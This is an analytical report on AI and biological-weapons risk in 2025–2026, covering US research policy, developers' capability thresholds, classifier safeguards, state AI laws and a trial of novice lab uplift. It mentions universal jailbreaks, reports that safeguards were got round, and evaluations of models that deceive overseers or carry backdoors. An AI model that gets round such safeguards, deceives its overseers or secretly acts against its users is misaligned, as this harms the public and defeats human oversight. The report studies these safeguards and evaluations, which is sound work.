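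A federally funded team could use a model such as Evo to design a new viral genome. Before applying for money to build the virus, the team would have to judge whether the result might meet the definition. This approach fits the view that a design poses no direct danger until somebody makes it, and it exempts much harmless modelling. But the controls on laboratory work apply only to people within the federal funding system, so they would not prevent a privately funded laboratory from building a design that a federally funded team had published.

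The exception for entities of concern reflects the security framing more than biological danger. Under the policy, federal agencies may not fund even harmless computer analysis in a listed country, while an American university may use federal money to design a dangerous agent, provided it does not try to make the agent. There are reasons to treat a rival state differently, such as the chance that it will use the results for weapons, but they depend on who does the work rather than how risky it is.

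OSTP promised to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the administration had not banned AI from hazardous biological projects. The administration was already promoting AI in science through the Genesis Mission, a programme launched in November 2025 to speed up research, with biotechnology among its priorities. A month before the new policy appeared, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had joined scientists in asking Congress to make DNA screening mandatory, because AI might reduce the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. AI had become a reason to worry about laboratory research, but OSTP's rules still mainly covered the research itself.

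### How scientists received it

Scientists disagreed more about what Trump's officials meant to prohibit than about whether risky research needs oversight. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI welcomed the plans for stronger oversight and DNA screening. Its main concern was the pause on gain-of-function research. Because the order did not define this research well, NTI feared that the pause could halt large areas of life science and leave the country less prepared for biological threats.

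Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter controls, gave Biden's 2024 policy an A minus. He found it much clearer than earlier guidance but wanted more information made public (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). A year later he cautiously supported Trump's order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, where he then worked. By the summer of 2026 he was unsure what the finished policy would do, and said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that agencies could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". A harsher critic in the same article thought officials intended to "put a chill" on all research connected with infectious disease. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), infectious disease and biosafety experts warned that the restrictions could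 weaken preparation for future outbreaks.

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH's director, Bhattacharya (2026), called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind and a "paradigm shift". Lipsitch's uncertainty about its effect seems better justified, because OSTP left so much to later guidance. Agencies had 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to publish guidance for institutions, although another passage allows 180 days for agencies' own guidance. Universities had until mid-January 2027 to establish review committees. The 2025 suspension, which covers potential as well as confirmed cases, remains in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. Delay therefore prolongs the strictest rule, including for work that reviewers might eventually approve.

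### An AI system to verify the weapons treaty

The laboratory dispute also led to Trump's most prominent statement about AI and biological weapons, in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the pandemic and said many countries were continuing risky research on biological weapons and man-made pathogens. He announced that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using a new "AI verification system that everyone can trust".

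The convention, a 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons, has no system for checking whether its members comply. In 2001 the United States refused to support a verification proposal that had taken years to negotiate, and talks then stagnated. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that verification is hard because the equipment and methods used to make a medicine can also make a weapon, so an inspector cannot easily tell which is intended. AI might help to find suspicious patterns in public information, but Fluegel knew of no expert who expected it to solve the problem alone. He valued the speech chiefly as a political signal from a country that had long resisted verification. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and NTI welcomed a president's attention to the treaty.

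The United States did very little to follow up on the plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by an observer who has attended meetings on the convention for 29 years, records that the White House and the State Department released no document explaining it. The United States also submitted no working paper on the plan at the treaty members' meeting that December. Instead it held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. UNODA's flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno as the main speaker.

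DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their voluntary reports under the treaty, flag worrying research, trace the source of an outbreak and improve the screening of DNA orders. These uses are plausible, and several might help prevent an attack, but they are not a verification system. DiNanno discussed verification only in his closing paragraph, where he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. His colleagues mostly avoided questions about how an AI system could earn the trust that Trump had promised. On the same day, Russia blocked the agenda of the formal meeting, although it had earlier praised the American idea.

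Diplomats continued to negotiate over verification in the ordinary way. By August 2026 they had agreed on almost all of a draft passage on what future talks about compliance and verification might cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That account does not mention an American AI system. The diplomats had five working days left, in December 2026, to settle the rest before their mandate expired.

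## Developers declare high biological capability, May to August 2025

In May 2025, shortly after Trump signed his order on laboratory research, Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google issued similar warnings about their models in July and August. No federal law required the companies to run the tests or publish the results. They were following safety frameworks they had written themselves, which call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold. None of the three concluded that a model had definitely crossed its threshold, though press reports sometimes gave that impression.

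### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. The company had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous CBRN requests. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model needs ASL-3 if it could "significantly assist" people who have basic scientific or technical training, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, in acquiring, making or using CBRN weapons. ASL-4 concerns help for state weapons programmes with moderate resources, and Anthropic judged Opus 4 to be far below that level.

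To measure uplift, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
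| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's analysis treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as keeping the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more as adding significant risk. The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it too close to that threshold to clear the model. That caution was reasonable, because such small groups give imprecise results. Moving the internet-only average to either end of its margin of error would change the ratio for Opus 4 to about 1.7 or 5.3. The trial was also poorly suited to proving danger, because the internet-only group averaged 25%, and even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of 4, below the threshold of 5. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error.

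Results on the other tests were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks that an AI agent had to complete by itself. Anthropic treats 0.80 as a sign of ASL-3 ability. The model beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Deloitte's specialists found that it substantially increased risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

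Most of these tests could only rule a capability out, so a high score was inconclusive. Anthropic had also decided in advance to use the stronger safeguards on its next top model, whether or not tests showed it needed them, to practise using them. In its announcement, Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

The new safeguards mainly consisted of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Vetted organizations could apply for exemptions. Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably defeat a model's protections, and offered rewards to people who found them. It reasoned that someone making a weapon would need help many times over a long period, so a trick that worked only once would be of limited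 use. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's parameters. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that anyone copying the large file of parameters is likely to be noticed. These controls were mainly meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic did not claim that they would stop the authoritarian governments that Vance had accused in Paris of stealing AI.

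Although the threshold covers all CBRN weapons, Anthropic itself worked almost entirely on biology. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks and gave the company only general results. At first, the classifiers blocked only material about biological weapons.

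### OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), revised that April, sets two biological and chemical thresholds. A model is "High" if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices with a basic relevant technical background, enabling them to create known threats. It is "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing a High model. It must stop developing a Critical model until the company has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

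OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach High biological capability. In June, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said OpenAI was more worried about people copying threats that experts already knew well than about entirely new ones (Fortune, 2025).

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and run code for a user, and treated it as having High biological capability. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It argued that its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and that small improvements could together take a model over it even if none looked important individually.

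On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the agent beat the 63% that only the top fifth of experts with doctorates had reached, but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus. When correcting faulty laboratory protocols in its own words, it scored below the median expert. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, gave it ten difficult questions that required extensive literature searches. The agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced attacker by months.

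OpenAI also tested novices, who were trained in science or engineering other than biology. They took one quiz with search engines and another with ChatGPT agent. The quizzes covered the toxin abrin and anthrax. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it, and on anthrax it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect and found none. This result is compatible with Anthropic's trial, because OpenAI's novices used the product with its safeguards on. The quizzes therefore measured how much help a novice could get from the product, and are weak evidence of what the underlying model could do.

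OpenAI's safeguards worked in layers. One AI model checked whether a conversation concerned biology. If it did, a second model checked whether the answer was safe to show. On deliberately difficult examples, the second model caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with weapons and planned to give vetted biologists a less restricted version. The UK AI Security Institute had found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI says it fixed them all.

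An outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, said these safeguards were "load-bearing" for the first time. OpenAI could previously argue that its models were too weak to be dangerous, but its argument for releasing one now depended on the safeguards working. An unknown jailbreak therefore mattered much more.

OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High when it released the model in August. This time its main stated reason was "organizational readiness" for later versions that might be more capable. SecureBio found GPT-5's reasoning version broadly similar in biological ability to o3, which OpenAI had released without the designation. The new label therefore reflected greater caution at OpenAI as much as a change in the models. That month OpenAI also released its gpt-oss models with open weights, so it could not monitor everyone who used them.

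### Google and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google calls its main capability thresholds critical capability levels and sets an "alert threshold" below each one. A model reaches the first critical level for CBRN if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for this level, but that Google needed more study to decide whether it had reached the level itself.

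Google tested Deep Think internally with multiple-choice questions and with open-ended ones that specialists graded. The model outscored Google's previous models on all three multiple-choice sets and often gave more detailed answers to the open-ended questions. Google concluded that Deep Think provided uplift in "some stages of some harm journeys", but kept the details secret to prevent misuse. Unlike a trial with human participants, neither type of test measures uplift directly. Google nevertheless added safeguards similar to its rivals', including blocking dangerous answers, monitoring for misuse and restricting abusive accounts.

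The three thresholds look similar, but the companies measured uplift against different alternatives.

| Developer and model | Whom the model might help | Compared with | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 | People with basic science or engineering training | Tools available in 2023 | Could not rule out that ASL-3 was necessary |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | No definitive evidence, but treated as High |
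| Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Actors with few resources | No generative AI | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided |

An early baseline makes a threshold easier to reach, because help that people could already get from older chatbots counts towards the total. Press coverage also dropped the original wording. Fortune (2025) explained that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. This matches OpenAI's definition of High, but OpenAI had not established that its product could provide such assistance.

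### Silence from other developers

Other companies with capable models seem to have made no comparable declaration that summer. xAI is the clearest example, because SecureBio tested its Grok 4 model alongside GPT-5. On a text-only virology test, Grok 4 scored 45.8% and GPT-5's reasoning version scored 46.0%. Grok 4 was somewhat ahead on molecular biology and well behind on the hardest set of questions. These scores do not prove that Grok 4 deserved the same label, but they show that the lack of a declaration was not evidence of a weaker model.

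xAI did take precautions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a policy of declining requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm, with further emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons. A refusal policy protects the public to some degree, but it does not tell anyone how much help the model could give if the policy failed.

Even the companies that declared high capability did not always publish safety information on time. In April, Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual model card, and that OpenAI had published the safety document for Deep Research weeks late. Neither company faced a federal penalty, because neither had a legal duty to publish.

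### The fight over state laws

Trump had revoked the order on which Biden's reporting scheme was based. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out in May 2025 that the United States had no binding rules on the most advanced AI systems and that the companies' frameworks were voluntary. That left regulation to the states, and Republicans in Congress tried to block it. The House of Representatives had passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a revised version.

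California then passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September. Since January 2026, companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million have had to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. These risks include expert-level help with CBRN weapons. The companies must also summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 53 lets each company set its own thresholds, so if it had been in force in the summer of 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have had to explain how they assessed biological risk but could still have decided what result counted as dangerous.

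On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules. The exemptions he requested covered child safety and some other subjects, but not biological or other catastrophic risks. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remained in force unless a court or Congress decided otherwise. The administration continued to describe biological weapons as a serious danger, but it opposed laws that would make companies disclose how they assessed that danger.

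### Why the companies declared anyway

The simplest explanation for these declarations is that the companies had promised to make them. Once they had published thresholds, they could be accused of breaking their own rules if they ignored a worrying test result, and they would face much worse if someone later used the model in an attack. Declaring too early was therefore less risky than declaring too late. Anthropic and OpenAI also said that they wanted experience with the safeguards before they were sure they needed them.

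Marketing may have influenced how the companies presented their declarations, since a warning that a model might help build a weapon also advertises the model's ability. The companies chose the thresholds, ran many of the tests and withheld some of the results, and OpenAI gave GPT-5 the High label although its biological ability was much like that of o3. But marketing is a weak explanation for the decision to add safeguards, which cost money to run and sometimes blocked legitimate work by biologists, who are potential customers. A company interested only in publicity could have praised its model's scientific ability without adding them. The companies also published unflattering results, including the critical errors in Anthropic's trial and the novices who gained almost nothing from ChatGPT agent.

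The other charge is that large developers exaggerate danger to obtain rules that only they can afford to follow. Vance had made the general point in Paris. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported SB 53's exemption for businesses with revenue below $500 million, which protects the start-ups Sacks said he was defending.

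That reply answers only part of the charge. SB 53 mostly requires what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already did, so they can comply more easily than a large rival that had no framework. But the charge is about lobbying, and it fits Anthropic much better than the others. OpenAI and Google had both asked the White House in March 2025 to override state AI laws before they declared that their models might be dangerous, so it is hard to see their declarations as part of a plan to attract regulation.

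### Thresholds and safeguards in 2026

Treating a model as highly capable in biology was an exceptional precaution in 2025 but soon became normal. In August 2026 OpenAI treated its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology and chemistry, including a version for free ChatGPT users. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Report* on Gemini 3 Pro records that CBRN also remained one of the four main risk areas when Google revised its framework in September 2025.

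Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In June 2026 it concluded that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed CB-2, but found that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A year earlier, Anthropic had thought Opus 4 unlikely to help experts to a worrying degree. At that time it defined ASL-4 as substantial uplift to state programmes with moderate resources, including by speeding up existing methods. The Mythos 5 finding comes close to that definition, so the model might have been harder to clear under ASL-4 than under CB-2.

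Outsiders struggle to judge such decisions because the most important evidence is often too sensitive to publish. Anthropic partly addressed this by letting SecureBio review an unredacted version of one of its risk reports. This is better than asking the public to trust a summary, but SecureBio is not a complete outsider, since Anthropic had already used SecureBio's tests on Opus 4.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that scientists had got round the safeguards. The 2025 thresholds were mainly about novices, but OpenAI's experts had expected people with laboratory experience to gain the most from AI. Safeguards that stop only novices would therefore fail to stop some of the users who could do the most with AI's help.

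Anthropic has weakened the commitment attached to its thresholds. In 2025 it was committed not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards. The policy it adopted in February 2026 no longer commits it to pause development when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, even if it judges a model dangerous and its safeguards inadequate. SB 53 allows a company to loosen its framework in this way if it publishes and explains the change.

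## The "demonstrable risks" statement of June 2025 and the evidence behind it

On 3 June 2025, shortly after Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The wording suggests that biology stayed on the list because someone had proved the danger. By then, testers had shown that AI models could answer hard virology questions, but no large trial had examined whether this helps an untrained person in a laboratory. The first such trial began three weeks after Lutnick's announcement and found no significant benefit.

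### What Lutnick announced

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would stay within NIST, help industry develop voluntary standards, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. It would work on evaluation methods with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments. It would also compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". CAISI therefore had to look for dangers in companies' products while acting as the industry's main contact in government and defending the same companies against foreign rules.

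Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" when it renamed its institute. Lutnick also dropped "Safety", but the new American name includes "Innovation" rather than "Security". Some earlier work also disappeared from the list of tasks. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described its vision in March 2024 as reducing the risks of AI models, with a focus on watermarking, which helps people tell AI-generated content from real content.

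Lutnick justified the change by complaining that officials before him had long used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no examples. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to its tests voluntarily. He may have meant Biden's reporting scheme, which used a national defence law to regulate AI developers, but Trump had already revoked the order behind it in January. Lutnick still accepted national security as a reason for government testing, since he promised in the same statement that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards".

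Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and urged lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing a month later, saw a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The continued evaluations supported Carson's reading, and the new duty to oppose foreign regulation supported Carvao's. The announcement did not mention a budget or new legal powers, so it did not settle whether the centre would have the resources and authority Carson wanted.

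### Three meanings of "demonstrable"

The department did not define "demonstrable risk". It could have meant harm that has already occurred, a capability that testers can measure, or a threat that security agencies already recognize. Each meaning produces a different list of risks.

If a risk is demonstrable only once it has caused harm, biological risk did not qualify in June 2025, because there was no publicly known biological attack in which AI had helped. Cybersecurity would qualify because criminals were already using AI, but so would bias and misinformation, because there were many documented cases of both. This definition would exclude two of the department's three examples and bring back subjects that the administration wanted to drop.

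Reading "demonstrable" as "measurable by testers" is closest to the department's own words, because the sentence before the list refers to "evaluations of AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security". Biology qualifies easily, since testers can ask a model difficult laboratory questions and compare its answers with those of experts. But they can also measure bias, for example by changing only the name on a job application and seeing whether the model's assessment changes. They can test for some forms of loss of control too, such as deceiving an overseer, as the UK institute planned to do from the start. Measurability therefore explains why the list included biology, but not why it left out bias and loss of control.

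The list makes most sense if "demonstrable" meant "familiar to security agencies", which had long dealt with biological, chemical and cyber attacks but not with biased hiring software.

| Meaning of "demonstrable" | Biological weapons | Bias and misinformation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm has already occurred | No known case involving AI | Yes | No clear case by June 2025 |
| Testers can measure the capability | Yes | Yes | In part |
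| Security agencies already recognize the threat | Yes | Mainly when an adversary is responsible | Not clearly |

The department's treatment of foreign AI supports this reading. It told CAISI to assess whether adversaries' AI systems spread "malign foreign influence", and to consider the "possibility" that they contain backdoors or secretly behave in harmful ways. Misinformation could therefore still be a concern if it came from an adversary's system, as could a model that secretly acted against its user, which is close to what researchers mean by loss of control. The department did not require anyone to demonstrate that danger before CAISI considered it.

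This interpretation has two problems. First, the list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, which are at least as familiar to security agencies. The words "such as" leave room for them, though, and officials may have expected other agencies to run those tests in secret, since CAISI was to lead only unclassified work. Second, the department never said that "demonstrable" meant "familiar". The word ordinarily means that somebody can show the risk to be real. By that standard, the case for including biology depends on what tests of AI models had shown.

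### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biological test in 2025 was the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to measure how well a person or an AI model can solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. They concern experiments that have gone wrong, so they are meant to capture know-how that textbooks leave out. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of an AI model called Beam, the questions have potential dual-use relevance but exclude explicitly hazardous material.

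Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the number of questions as 322. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists 279, of which 172 require interpreting an image. Some developers test their models only on the text-only questions, so their scores are not comparable with results on the full test.

About three dozen leading experts each took part of the test and averaged 22%. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Later models scored 55% to 61%, which Hindustan Times compares to the performance of teams of top virologists.

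The experts' low average partly reflects how hard the questions are. Virologists fail less often in the laboratory, where they can look things up, ask colleagues and try again. A model that beats 94% of them on these questions does not know more virology than they do in general, but its score is still a strong result on troubleshooting, the kind of help that Sandbrink had thought would matter most.

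Much of this ability is lost when a novice uses the models. In a study published in February 2026 by the research division of Scale AI, an American AI company, biology novices who took the test with help from language models scored 28%. That is above the experts' average but about half of what the latest models scored alone. The comparison is rough because the novices may have used weaker models, but a large gap is plausible, since a novice may leave out an important detail or fail to notice which of two answers is wrong.

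In June 2025, officials could cite a capability that testers had measured. Determining whether it created a risk required a different kind of experiment, one that tested what people could do with it.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) described the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or lasted only a short time.

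The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. The organizers told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of available materials included some they did not need.

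Together, the tasks resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. In the three core tasks, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA into plasmids and produce a virus. The organizers also set a warm-up exercise in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA. For safety, they chose a virus that cannot replicate by itself and is generally simpler to build than influenza. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

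| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The prespecified main result was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Five people completed them with only the internet and four with AI. None of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference either, though cell culture came close. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, at 80% against 63%. But that comparison leaves out the people who gave up, and it was one of many, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

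AI seemed to help people get started. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the last one in assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them without contamination. Over the eight weeks, people with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

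The researchers also found no sign that participants who used AI more heavily did better at cell culture. The UK AI Security Institute reported the opposite pattern in its studies of novices, but those studies are unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell why the results differ without the details.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. Those companies benefit from a finding of little danger, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The researchers also registered the main outcome before they started, which makes it hard to choose a convenient result afterwards.

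### What "no significant difference" rules out

With only nine successes among 153 people, chance could easily have hidden a real effect. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate. The observed success rate was about a fifth lower with AI (ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

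Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and forecasters with good track records predicted 12% and 27%. Because far fewer people finished, the trial had less power, meaning a smaller chance of detecting a real effect. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it, compared with 73% if AI had tripled the odds.

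The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which lies inside the confidence interval, so the trial did not disprove that proportional effect. But it is evidence against the absolute gain they predicted, 15 successes per 100 people, since a standard calculation from the nine successes suggests that the largest plausible gain was about 7 per 100. A fivefold increase is also very unlikely, because it would have meant about 25 successes in the AI group instead of four.

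The researchers also built a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between participants. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%. This suggests a modest benefit, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The analysis also draws much of its information from the easier tasks, where enough people succeeded to allow a comparison.

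None of these figures measures the chance that a novice could make a weapon. The organizers supplied the laboratory, the equipment and most of the materials, simplified the DNA task, and let participants do each task separately instead of carrying one product through all of them. These conditions made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and ask other people for help, all of which the organizers prohibited.

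In a METR post, one of the trial's co-authors warned that trials like this one may underestimate what AI can do outside them, because the results depend on the user's skill with the model as well as the model's ability. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images of failed experiments. The co-author still argued that the trial was informative, because it surprised most of the experts, led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, and showed how much novices can do with the internet alone, which specialists had argued about for years.

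### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

AI may have helped so little because the novices lacked practical skill that no chatbot can provide, or because the chatbots gave them bad advice. Better models could solve the problem of bad advice but would do little about the lack of skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

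They looked closely at DNA assembly, the only task at which the AI group did worse. Before any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them. This could be done on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 got far enough to request materials. The original researchers judged that 56 of them had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to produce the correct plasmids. This suggested that most people had failed at the practical stage.

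The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using a wrong combination, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left only 29 who had tried something that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the practical stage was up to 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

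Hong and colleagues had noted that the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for this task. The new analysis shows how much these errors may have mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and answer badly worded questions better. They concluded that a new trial could show more uplift.

That is a reasonable prediction, but the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory, so the others might not have reached 41% even with perfect advice. More than half of those with a workable plan still failed. Even with better advice on choosing DNA, participants would still face the virus production task, which most never completed. SecureBio also designed the Virology Capabilities Test, so it has some interest in showing that high scores on written tests matter in practice.

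Only another trial could settle the question, and no randomized laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have appeared by November 2026. METR's post suggests running one about every six months. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading written test, and adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are there. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, because developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new models appeared while the 2025 trial was running.

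### Can written tests show a danger?

Sceptics think the written tests measure knowledge and are weak evidence of the ability to make a weapon. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that an attacker cannot just put genetic material into cells and hope that a virus emerges. The laboratory trial supports his view, since models that beat virologists on written tests did not help novices finish the laboratory work. One reason may be that the test questions are written by experts, who use the correct terms and include the relevant facts, while a novice may not know what to ask.

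Even trained scientists seem to gain less from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less with laboratory work. Laboratory work is also only part of the task. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organization's research on AI and biotechnology, calls getting information from a model "one small step" on a long path with technical, operational and motivational barriers. She says the whole path is hard to test, so researchers have to rely on snapshots of parts of it, and she does not conclude that the risk is small.

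Some researchers have responded by making the tests more practical. Because answering questions well does not prove that a model can carry out a task with many steps, *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on work that combines biology with software. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In one experiment, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA. A robot could replace some of the manual skill that the novices lacked, though the user would need access to one.

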